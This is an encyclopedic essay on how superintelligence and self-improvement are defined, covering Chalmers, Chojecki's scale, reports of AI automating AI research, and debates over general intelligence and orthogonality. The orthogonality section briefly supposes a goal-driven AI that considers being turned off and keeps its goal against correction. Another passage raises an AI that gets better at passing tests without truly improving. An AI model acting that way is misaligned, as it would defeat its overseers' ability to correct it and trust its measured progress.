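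Chollet allows for two ways of exceeding human intelligence. A system could learn more efficiently than people over the same range of tasks, even if it never did anything that people can't, or it could cover a wider range, even if it learned each task as slowly as a person does. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds "all computable tasks" too broad could restrict universal intelligence to tasks of current and future human interest, or give those tasks more weight. This would make the scale more useful for judging real systems, but somebody would have to decide whose interest counts, as with Bostrom's "domains of interest".

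## Self-improvement as a defining feature or as a consequence

Most definitions of superintelligence state how capable a system must be and leave open whether it can improve itself. Some writers add self-improvement to the definition, and a US Senate bill, S. 2938, includes a clause on self-modification. I. J. Good instead inferred self-improvement from capability. Genewein and colleagues treat it as one of four routes to superintelligence, which implies that one could arise without it. Comparing these positions first requires knowing what counts as self-improvement, because people use the term for very different things.

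### What counts as self-improvement

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It trained on these games, and as it improved, its games became better training data. It reached a superhuman level in all three, but its learning algorithm stayed the same. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills, AlphaZero therefore became more skilled but not more intelligent.

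If learning under a fixed algorithm counts as self-improvement, a spam filter that learns from its user's corrections improves itself. On a stricter reading, the system has to rewrite its own program. On another, it has to design and train a successor. The original system doesn't get better in that case, so "self" has to mean the line of systems rather than any one of them. On the loosest reading, a laboratory improves itself when its staff use AI to develop better AI.

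| What happens | What gets better | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A system learns under a fixed algorithm | Its skill | AlphaZero |
| A system rewrites its own program | The program, perhaps including how it learns | The Darwin Gödel Machine, described below |
| A system builds its successor without human help | The next system | Anthropic says it has not reached this |
| People use AI to develop better AI | The next system | Every leading AI laboratory |

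Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ in how much human involvement they allow. Genewein and colleagues use the term for any process in which AI helps with AI research, which leads to better AI, which helps more. They mean "self" in a purely structural sense, so the process only has to feed back into itself. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic reserves the term for a model that builds its successor fully autonomously. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes something in between, a system that can improve itself with little or no human help.

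Laboratories already meet the loosest of these standards. Toner, Beers and colleagues wrote in *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026) that AI systems were increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produce, on average, eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Genewein and colleagues also mention automated searches for better network designs and automated tuning of training settings.

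The loosest standard, that people use the machine to build a better machine, doesn't require AI. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, so a chip manufacturer of the 1980s would meet it. A self-improvement criterion that doesn't specify how much the machine must contribute therefore excludes almost nothing.

Self-improvement can take several forms. Genewein and colleagues compare improvements in code, training methods and chip designs to genetic evolution. They compare the growing stock of reusable results, such as proofs, software tools, simulators and training data, to culture. AlphaZero improved in this cultural way, since its code didn't change. A group of systems can also get better at dividing up its work, then use the resources it saves to grow and specialise further. They note that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had had to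 find or grow his own food, even with all the right textbooks. It is unclear how much this kind of improvement matters for AI, since today's groups of AI systems gain mostly from working in parallel and their specialisation is often superficial.

### Self-improvement as part of the definition

Yudkowsky's *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001) made self-improvement a defining feature of a "seed AI", a program designed to understand its own code, rewrite it and get better at rewriting it. A seed AI can start well below human level. The idea is attractive because programmers would only have to build something that can begin improving itself.

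Yudkowsky's term "seed AI" describes a starting point. A seed AI might stop improving early, and a superintelligence might develop from something that was never a seed AI. The term therefore gives no reason to include self-improvement in the definition of superintelligence.

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, does require it. The astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilisations by the energy they could extract, and Chojecki ranks AI systems from AAI-0, fixed automation, to AAI-5, superintelligence. Each system gets a score from 0 to 1 on ten axes, including planning, memory and self-revision. A weighted geometric mean combines these into an overall capability score, $C$. The self-improvement coefficient, $\kappa$, is the rate at which capability rises with the resources used, $R$:

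$$\kappa = \frac{dC}{dR}$$

For example, if a system's capability rises from 0.50 to 0.53 while it uses $1,000 of computing and staff time, its average $\kappa$ is 0.03 per thousand dollars.

Chojecki also tries to measure how far an improvement is the system's own work. In his example, an agent gives itself a new indexing tool, and its score on held-back tasks rises from 0.78 to 0.84. A frozen copy's score also rises, from 0.78 to 0.80, so he attributes only 0.04 of the gain to the tool. He then multiplies this by a factor for how much of the proposing, implementing and checking the agent did without people. A factor of 0.9 gives a final score of 0.036. This makes "self" a matter of degree, which suits real systems better than asking whether people were involved at all.

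To reach AAI-2, "Self-Improving AI", a system needs a positive $\kappa$ for seven consecutive days in at least one domain. AAI-4, "Full AGI", requires parity with human professionals across all the test's task families and sustained self-improvement across domains. An AAI-5 system must beat teams of experts by a statistically significant margin. In at least 80% of the families, its self-improvement must also not be slowing down, measured on a scale that stretches out gains near the maximum score.

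Suppose a system surpasses every team of experts in every family of tasks, but its developers have permanently frozen its program and connection strengths. Its self-revision score is zero. The overall score is a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together, so it is also zero. The system can reach at most AAI-1, which Chojecki describes as the class of AutoGPT, a 2023 program that let a language model set itself tasks. Yet if this system could cure diseases that whole research institutes had failed to cure, hardly anyone would deny that it was superintelligent just because its developers had turned off updates.

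The example is plausible because developers already freeze most models after training. A frozen system could still keep up with events by saving notes to memory and reading them later, without changing its program.

Chojecki could reply that his scale measures autonomy, and an autonomous system has to maintain and extend itself when nobody else does. That is a good reason to measure self-improvement, but not to call the top level "superintelligence", because the frozen system seems to be superintelligent in the sense people already use.

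### Programs that improve themselves

Some programs improve themselves without being anywhere near superintelligent. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a theoretical one, the Gödel machine, which rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help. Genewein and colleagues note that the machine needs complete knowledge of itself, and that Gödel's incompleteness theorems limit it, because some true statements about a program cannot be proved in the system the machine uses.

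The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests changes to its own code instead of proving that they help. It is a coding agent, meaning a language model with a program around it that supplies tools and instructions. The agent proposes changes to that program, tries the new versions on programming problems and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Its score on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. The agent rewrote only part of itself, since the language model stayed the same.

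Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, uses language models to propose changes to programs and automatic tests to choose among them. One of its discoveries cut training time by about 1% for Gemini, the family of models AlphaEvolve relies on. This is a feedback loop, but a weak one, because a 1% saving in training time does not make the next model noticeably better at finding further savings.

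Self-improvement is therefore not sufficient for superintelligence. Chojecki agrees, since self-improving AAI-2 systems are well below AGI. But he offers a proof that any AAI-3 system, or "baby AGI", will become superintelligent in finite time under certain assumptions. One is that the system's score on every axis rises by at least some minimum amount per unit of resources until it reaches the required threshold. If a score is 0.2 short and rises by at least 0.01 per unit, it will reach the threshold within 20 units. He assumes the same about the system's margin over human experts.

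The mathematics is easy to accept, but the assumptions rule out stalled progress, the main way a system could fail. The proof is like showing that a car will reach the coast if it never drops below 30 miles an hour and never runs out of road.

### Good's inference

Good argued in the opposite direction, from capability to self-improvement. His ultraintelligent machine should surpass its designers at everything, including designing machines.

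Good compares the machine with individuals, but hundreds of engineers may have built it. A machine can be a better designer than each of them without being better than all of them working together. Genewein and colleagues' definition of ASI avoids this problem because it requires a system to outperform groups as large as a whole research field. Many copies of Good's machine running at once might also outperform the engineers as a group.

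A better designer may also be unable to design a better machine because no better design exists. Similarly, someone who climbs much better than Edmund Hillary still can't get higher than the top of Everest. Good assumed that machines far better than the first ultraintelligent one were possible and that it could design them. This seems likely, since engineers rarely get the best possible design the first time, but it doesn't follow from the definition.

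The inference also depends on the word "all" in Good's definition. Bostrom's definition uses "virtually all", which would allow a superintelligence to be poor at AI research. It would be strange for this to happen by accident, because AI research draws on mathematics, programming and planning, and the system would be superb at those. But developers might cause it deliberately, for example by removing what the system had learned about training AI models. The result could be a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense that couldn't build a better system.

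Even where the inference works, it shows only that the machine could design a better one. The frozen system in the earlier example might be able to design an excellent successor but never be asked to. It would satisfy a criterion that requires the ability to build a more capable successor, but not Chojecki's, which requires actual improvement. A definition has to make clear whether it requires the ability or the improvement itself.

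### Chalmers's argument from AI to AI++

The philosopher David Chalmers made Good's reasoning more explicit in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for a superintelligence. He suggested that an AI++ would be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

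1. AI will exist one day.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.
4. So AI++ will exist one day.

Each step includes the qualification "absent defeaters". Defeaters include disasters, a decision to stop and anything else that keeps systems from using their ability to create other systems.

Chalmers supported the step from AI to AI+ (AI beyond human level) with the idea of an extendible method, which people can improve to produce more intelligent systems. Programming and machine learning are probably extendible methods, but having children is not. If people build human-level AI by an extendible method, they can keep improving the method and build AI+.

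To support the step from AI+ to AI++, he argued that an AI+ would be better than people at designing AI. It could therefore create a system more intelligent than itself, and that system could do the same. He relied on a proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

The argument depends on this thesis because, without it, every system could be more intelligent than its designer and still none might get far beyond people. Suppose intelligence has a numerical scale and the first AI+ scores 110. If each system designs one that scores 10% higher, the eighth successor scores about 236, and scores keep rising without limit. If instead the gain halves every time, so that scores go up by 10, then 5, then 2.5, each system still scores higher than its designer, but none ever reaches 130. Chalmers recognised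 diminishing returns as a possible obstacle, though he doubted that they would prevent the explosion.

The calculation depends on a scale of intelligence, and many people doubt that one exists. Chalmers offered another version of the argument that doesn't use the notion of intelligence. It starts with any ability, G, such that systems with at least human-level G can create systems with proportionately more of it. Skill at designing AI systems might be an example. If another ability that people care about, H, tends to rise with G, both will grow enormously unless there are defeaters.

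This version can persuade someone who thinks intelligence is many separate things, but its conclusion is narrower, covering only growth in G and in whatever rises with G. Mathematical ability might well rise with skill at designing AI. It is less clear that general wisdom or social skill would, and Bostrom included both in his 1998 definition of superintelligence. To conclude that superintelligence in his sense would follow, one has to check each of these abilities separately.

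### One route among several

Genewein and colleagues define ASI without mentioning self-improvement. They describe four routes from AGI to ASI, and recursive improvement is only one of them. Developers could also scale up existing methods with more computing power, more data and larger models, or discover new methods. The fourth route is for many AGIs to form a group that is far more capable than its members, much as a research institute can solve problems that no single scientist could.

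Scaling is the clearest case of superintelligence without self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level AGIs, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's systems. They find it hard to argue that this would not be ASI, even though each AGI remains at human level. In principle, people could build all the hardware and write all the software.

They estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year. Each year, hardware provides 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms get about three times as much out of the same computing. The product is 11.25, which they round down. Ten years of this growth would make it possible to run ten billion AI systems for every one that can run today, which is more than the number of people on Earth. But part of this growth already comes from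 algorithms and chips that AI helped to design, so in practice the scaling route will probably involve recursive improvement.

More computing power isn't always enough. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic problem, including chess, where progress came from better ways to search. That is one reason new methods might matter, though Genewein and colleagues think progress through them is nearly impossible to forecast.

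In the route through groups, AGIs might form automated companies or trade in markets. An AGI chief executive could communicate quickly enough to talk to every employee, so the company would need fewer layers of management. A group that grows once, on a fixed budget, gains ability through organisation, not self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues count it as recursive improvement if the group uses the savings from specialising to grow and specialise again.

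The routes can overlap, and Genewein and colleagues expect progress on several at once, but this doesn't affect the definition. If a superintelligence could come about without improving itself, then self-improvement isn't necessary for being one. Similarly, an aeroplane doesn't have to be built in a factory, though nearly all of them are.

### How much AI research AI systems do

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. According to Raj, the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, fully autonomous operation. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large chunks of work under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

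Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but none was at AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AL5 system would identify a problem, decide what to do about it, then develop, test and deploy a solution with nobody involved.

To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and separate Claude evaluators assigned the levels, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The score would therefore be higher if Claude overestimated its own contribution.

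The rise from under 1% to 26% may also exaggerate the change. If Claude was already close to AL4 on many tasks in February, a modest improvement could have brought all of them to AL4 at about the same time.

The index doesn't measure how much faster the research goes. If the 26% were a share of working time and AI made that part instantaneous, the other 74% would take as long as before, so the whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the parts nobody has sped up limit the gain. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

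In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI claimed that, by its own measurements, it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. Help Net Security (2026) added in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that people had to intervene in more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours. A system that needs this supervision is a long way from one that builds its successor alone.

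Outside researchers have since tried to measure the pace of progress. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with access to internal data, test results for unreleased models and interviews with staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the main result was that, as of October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks at nearly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

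On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the speed-up was 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model had earlier put it at 1.7 times. METR attributes the difference to its having included newer, unreleased models.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and it estimates very roughly that 80% comes from the use of AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would have added about 0.7, and the pace without it would have been about 1.2. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and makes few fully autonomous contributions. The speed-up is therefore recursive improvement under Genewein and colleagues' definition but not under Anthropic's.

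The number is open to doubt. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and models may improve faster on these than on others. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. METR acknowledges that automating more of the research could make its figure an underestimate.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, and that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

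Anthropic employees gave a much higher figure in informal polls, estimating that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because making one person faster doesn't make a whole company faster by the same amount. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic risk report, had already warned that such surveys are hard to calibrate. It also pointed out that AI research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it, a possibility that definitions requiring full autonomy would miss.

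### Whether the acceleration can last

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that Good and Chalmers give too little reason to expect acceleration to continue. Ideas usually get harder to find as a field matures. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that some steps can't go faster just because others do, and that large improvements in hardware or software may bring only small gains in intelligence.

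One reply is that the supply of researchers can grow too. Chip companies had to hire and train every additional engineer, whereas a better AI system can provide more and better research effort as soon as it runs. The outcome then depends on whether the available research effort grows faster than the effort needed.

Suppose AI systems do all the research, each doubling of their capability doubles the research they do per month, and the first doubling takes 12 months. The table shows how long later doublings take if each needs a given multiple of the research the previous one needed.

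| Research needed for each new doubling | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
| 2 times as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 times as much | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months |

With a multiple of 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth. Nothing real can grow infinitely, so something must eventually slow it down. With a multiple of 3, progress slows even though AI systems do all the research and keep getting better at it.

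Bottlenecks also affect the result. Digital researchers still have to wait for experiments, some of which need ever more computing power, and for factories to make new chips. If these delays mean that doubling capability multiplies the research done by only 1.4, even a multiple of 1.5 leads to a gradual slowdown.

Genewein and colleagues suggest that more capable systems might need fewer experiments because they would choose better ones. But they raise what they call the evaluation problem. A system needs reliable feedback to tell whether a change has improved its general intelligence, and nobody yet knows how to provide enough of it for abilities beyond the human level. An AI that relied on poor feedback could keep getting better at passing tests without improving at anything else.

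METR's figures don't settle the question, because a single year of faster progress is compatible with every row of the table. A useful new tool can raise the pace of research once without raising it again. METR saw no evidence of major obstacles over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this, and its view of the obstacles changed several times during the study.

Another reply to Thorstad is that Chalmers's conclusion needs only a burst of improvement that reaches AI++, even if the acceleration then stops. Thorstad's objection is therefore stronger against an unlimited intelligence explosion than against a limited one, although nobody knows how many doublings would separate a human-level system from a superintelligent one.

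The dispute matters more for definitions like Chojecki's, which require that self-improvement not slow down in most families of tasks. If Thorstad is right about diminishing returns, a system could far surpass every team of experts and still stop counting as a superintelligence because further improvements had become harder to find.

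## The case that intelligence and superintelligence are not well defined

The dispute over diminishing returns assumes that "more intelligent" has a definite meaning. Some researchers and writers doubt this, for four independent reasons. They argue that no intelligence is general, that intelligence consists of many abilities and has no overall amount, that the word changes its meaning partway through arguments, and that people use it to praise and sell things as much as to describe them.

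### Whether any intelligence is general

In late 2025 Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks the phrase means human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. He does not object to the word "intelligence" by itself, and defines it as predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan.

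Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, argue that evolution made people good at what survival required, such as moving around and handling objects. In their view, people's intelligence seems general to them only because they can't perceive what they are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better.

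They also rely on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Every search method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems, so a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others.

Prediction works in much the same way. Suppose a forecaster sees the first two digits of a three-digit sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses the third. One forecaster always guesses that the third digit will match the second, and another always guesses that it will differ. Of the eight possible sequences, the first forecaster is right about 000, 011, 100 and 111, and the second is right about the other four. No rule gets more than four right, because each opening pair is followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another.

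The tie depends on counting all eight sequences equally. If 000 and 111 are each three times as common as each of the others, the first forecaster is right two-thirds of the time and the second only one-third. The theorem therefore allows one agent to be better than another across the problems that actually arise, if its assumptions suit those problems. The definition of universal intelligence includes such an assumption, because it gives simpler environments more weight.

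Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that a learner dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. But tasks share skills, and a child who learns to add doesn't have to learn each sum separately. They accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks have a common structure. It can also do harm when the tasks compete for capacity inside a model. How much performance a learner gives up to be general therefore depends on the tasks.

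Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds our laundry, because a specialist will usually beat a generalist built with the same resources. This may be good engineering advice, but a superintelligence only has to outperform people. A laptop is slower than purpose-built hardware at many calculations but still does them far faster than any person. Goldfeder and colleagues also allow that a system could match the specialists by containing specialised parts and sending each task to the right one. A definition based on performance would count that as a single, very capable system.

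### General and universal intelligence

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree. He called a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is general in this sense, and he thinks brains and today's large AI models approximate one.

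Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. For example, a hundred yes-or-no facts can combine in $2^{100}$ ways. A rule that assigns an arbitrary answer to each combination takes $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) bits to write down, far more than a brain could store. Nearly all possible rules are like this. However, they have no pattern to exploit, and nobody needs them to treat an illness or run a school.

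If "general" means able to handle every possible problem, nothing finite is general. Hassabis's sense is too broad because it allows unlimited time and memory, with which even a laptop could try every possible program until it found one that fitted the data. The useful sense is between these two: a system is general if it can do or learn a wide range of worthwhile things with the time and memory it actually has. Hassabis's best example, that people evolved as hunter-gatherers yet invented chess and the Boeing 747, fits this sense.

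Much of the dispute is therefore about a name. LeCun objected to using "general" to mean human-level, according to Particle.news' *Musk Backs Hassabis in Public Clash With LeCun Over 'General Intelligence'*. Anyone who agrees with him can say "human-level AI" instead, without changing the ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues test. Goldfeder and colleagues anticipate this reply. They say that semantics matter when a field defines its final goal, because people who believe humans are general may aim only to imitate them. That is a good reason to choose a different goal, but it doesn't make the goal of human-level AI meaningless.

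### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues think a useful definition has to be feasible, internally consistent and possible to assess. They reject Hendrycks and colleagues' definition as inconsistent because it uses "general" to describe something human. They also reject the OpenAI Charter's definition because an evaluator would have to test an ever-growing set of jobs.

Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent a score and doesn't require any agent to do well in every computable environment. The score can therefore be useful even if no agent does well in all of them. Critics who call the definition infeasible because no finite system could do so misunderstand its purpose.

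They propose aiming for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) instead. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. It is measured by how quickly it acquires new skills. They consider this close to Chollet's definition, except that they refuse to call it general and don't want to benchmark progress against human intelligence.

The proposal's main advantage is that speed of learning is easier to measure than performance on every job in the economy. But SAI is at least as broad as the concepts it is meant to replace. "Any task humans can do" covers even more than Bostrom's "virtually all domains of interest". The definition also still compares AI with people, through the word "exceed". Goldfeder and colleagues don't say how fast an SAI must learn, and they deliberately leave open what makes a task useful.

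Their argument does count against definitions that demand ability at everything. Bostrom's definition only requires a superintelligence to be much better than people at nearly everything that interests them, so such a system could still be as specialised as people are.

### Many abilities and no single amount

The technology writer Kevin Kelly goes further in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium. He argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. If it had only one, zoologists should be able to rank the intelligence of a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus, and he knows of no evidence for such a ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it put thousands of acorns, which no person could do, but it is much worse than people at most other things.

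Kelly imagines a large space of possible minds, with human minds in one corner. His examples include a mind that can conceive of a greater mind but can't build one, and a mind that can build one but isn't self-aware enough to conceive of it. It isn't obvious which of these two is more intelligent.

*Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, answers Kelly with an example from baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major-league centre fielder is better than the post's author at each of these, and so is a better centre fielder, even though the skill has many dimensions. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, gives the general rule that an agent becomes more intelligent if it improves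 on at least one dimension without getting worse on any other.

This rule leaves many pairs unranked. Suppose we compare two systems on ten abilities, and being better at one has no connection with being better at another. The chance that one system is better at all ten is 1 in 512. That chance is higher if the abilities tend to go together, but statistical evidence is needed to determine how much higher. Kelly is therefore right that many questions about which of two minds is smarter have no answer.

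But the comparison between a superintelligence and people is supposed to be extremely lopsided. Kelly predicts that AI systems will surpass people in many dimensions but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He may be right, but his prediction makes sense only if the idea of an entity that does it all better makes sense too. Such an entity would be a superintelligence, so this part of his case is about whether one will exist, not what the word means.

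A reader who commented on the Princeton post objected that people know the component skills of centre fielding but not those of intelligence. This is a real gap: Burnell and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues each list ten abilities, and the lists differ. The gap matters only when a system does badly at something that is on one plausible list but not on another. If a system far outperformed people on every proposed list, its classification would not depend on which list was used.

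### What a quantity requires

The newsletter Notes from the Circus bases a more precise objection on the work of the psychologist Joel Michell. He argued in 1997 that amounts of a quantity such as length can be ordered, and that larger amounts consist of smaller ones added together. Two one-metre rods laid end to end are as long as a two-metre rod, but nobody has shown that amounts of intelligence add up in this way. A person with an IQ of 140 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70, because an IQ score gives only a position relative to other people.

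The newsletter compares this with the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals by which can scratch which. Its steps do not represent equal increases in hardness. Topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, but corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond is about four times as hard as corundum.

This argument defeats claims that have no clear meaning unless intelligence can be measured in units. *Debates on the Nature of Artificial General Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2024) quotes, as an extreme example, the prediction that AI will become "thousands or millions of times more intelligent than we are". Another such claim is Sam Altman's statement that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.

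A definition of superintelligence only requires ranking intelligences, not measuring the differences between them. Mineralogists could say that diamond was harder than everything else they had tested, even before anyone had measured how much harder. Even Bostrom's "greatly exceeds" needs no unit if it means nearly always winning. We can say that a chess player who wins 99 games out of 100 is much better than her opponent without measuring amounts of chess ability.

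### Separating the mind from the body and from other people

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies AI and cognition, questions whether cognitive abilities can be separated from physical ones. Early researchers expected machines to take over all human work. They then learned that it is much easier to build a program that wins at chess than a robot that folds laundry or fixes plumbing, and AGI came to mean only the ability to do "cognitive tasks".

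Mitchell reports that many people who study biological intelligence doubt that one can separate its cognitive part from the rest and capture it in a machine without a body. Human thinking draws on physical and emotional experience and depends on society. She thinks the ability to understand, coordinate with and learn from others probably matters more to a person's success than "optimization power".

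The objection that intelligence depends on having a body does not undermine performance-based definitions, because they set a test without specifying how a system must come to pass it. If no machine could reason well about people without having had a body, that would be a discovery about how to build an AGI. The objection that intelligence is social is harder to answer. When a diplomat negotiates a treaty, some of the achievement belongs to her embassy, her predecessors and the country she represents. A definition that compares a machine with "a human" at negotiation has to specify how much of this support each gets, as well as which tools each can use.

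### The same word in two premises

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, say explicitly that undefined terms are not their main complaint. They think a well-known argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The argument, as they reconstruct it, is roughly:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and it would be beyond their control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis.)
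3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity.

They argue that "intelligence" in the first premise means general intelligence, which covers everything human minds do, while in the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective ways to reach a given goal. An argument that changes the meaning of a word between its premises is invalid, even if both premises are true.

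Müller and Cannon then try using the same sense of intelligence in both premises. If both concern general intelligence, the second premise becomes doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and change them, sometimes for ethical reasons, so a superintelligence that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains should be able to do this too. If both concern instrumental intelligence, the first premise becomes doubtful. A program that considers only moves on a Go board threatens nobody, however well it plays. To become dangerous, it has to consider things outside the game, such as the fact that it can't win if somebody turns it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can do this would not also consider whether winning at Go is worth so much.

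Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. Suppose an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips considers protecting ecosystems instead. It needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. By that standard, it should nearly always keep its present goal.

He also distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. Similarly, an AI that cares only about Go may fully understand the claim that killing everyone is bad and reject it, because the claim is false by the AI's own standard of "bad". A historian can likewise work out what a medieval monastery's rule required without feeling any need to obey it.

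He admits that this reply could fail. If there are objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and if knowing them compels an agent to act on them, then a superintelligence would give up its goal of making paperclips. He doubts that all three conditions hold but can't rule it out. He also concedes that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that final goals can be stable.

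The disagreement is about an unstated premise. If general intelligence includes abilities beyond instrumental intelligence, the second premise shows only that the instrumental part is compatible with any goals. The conclusion then follows only if the other abilities don't change an agent's goals. Häggström's examples defend this premise. Mitchell's view of people counts against it, since she thinks greater intelligence lets them foresee how their actions will affect others and adjust what they do.

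Whoever is right, Bostrom's definition of superintelligence is still usable, because the objection is to an argument. But the objection does show that the definition needs an addition. Ethical reasoning is presumably a domain of interest, so anyone who uses the definition in an argument should say whether excelling at ethical reasoning includes acting on its conclusions.

### Intelligence and power

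"Intelligence" can also be confused with "power". Legg and Hutter define intelligence in terms of achieving goals in a wide range of environments. Read loosely, this seems to make heads of state the most intelligent people alive, because a president can have a dam built by signing an order. It would also seem to rank Richard Trevithick below them, since he died poor despite pioneering the high-pressure steam engine.

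Their formula avoids this result because it compares agents in the same environment. A president starts with an army, a treasury and millions of people who accept her authority, so a fair test would give the engineer the same office or put both of them on the same desert island. Those advantages then count as part of the environment, and the formula measures intelligence only by what each person does in it.

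The distinction also affects arguments about superintelligence, including how to read "beyond their control" in the first premise above. In 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an essay that treats AI as a "normal technology". dkalish writes in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that people who worry about superintelligence assume more capable models will inevitably be more powerful, while Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions, incentives and regulation determine whether capability turns into power. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor add that many of the limits on an AI system's power are outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

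Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that no mind could work out how cells age just by reading every published paper, because the necessary experiments haven't been done.

Some cognitive abilities are nevertheless abilities to gain power. Bostrom's 1998 definition includes social skills, so a superintelligence in that sense would be far better than people at persuading and negotiating, and would probably gain more power than a person who started in the same position. Whether it could overcome the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor describe is an empirical question, and a definition that mentions only cognitive performance rightly leaves it open.

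### Words that praise and sell

The philosopher W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some concepts, such as art and democracy, are "essentially contested". People use these words as praise, but what they are praising has several parts, and they can reasonably disagree about which parts matter most. Each side knows that others use the word differently and keeps defending its own use. More evidence would not settle the dispute, because it is partly about what is valuable.

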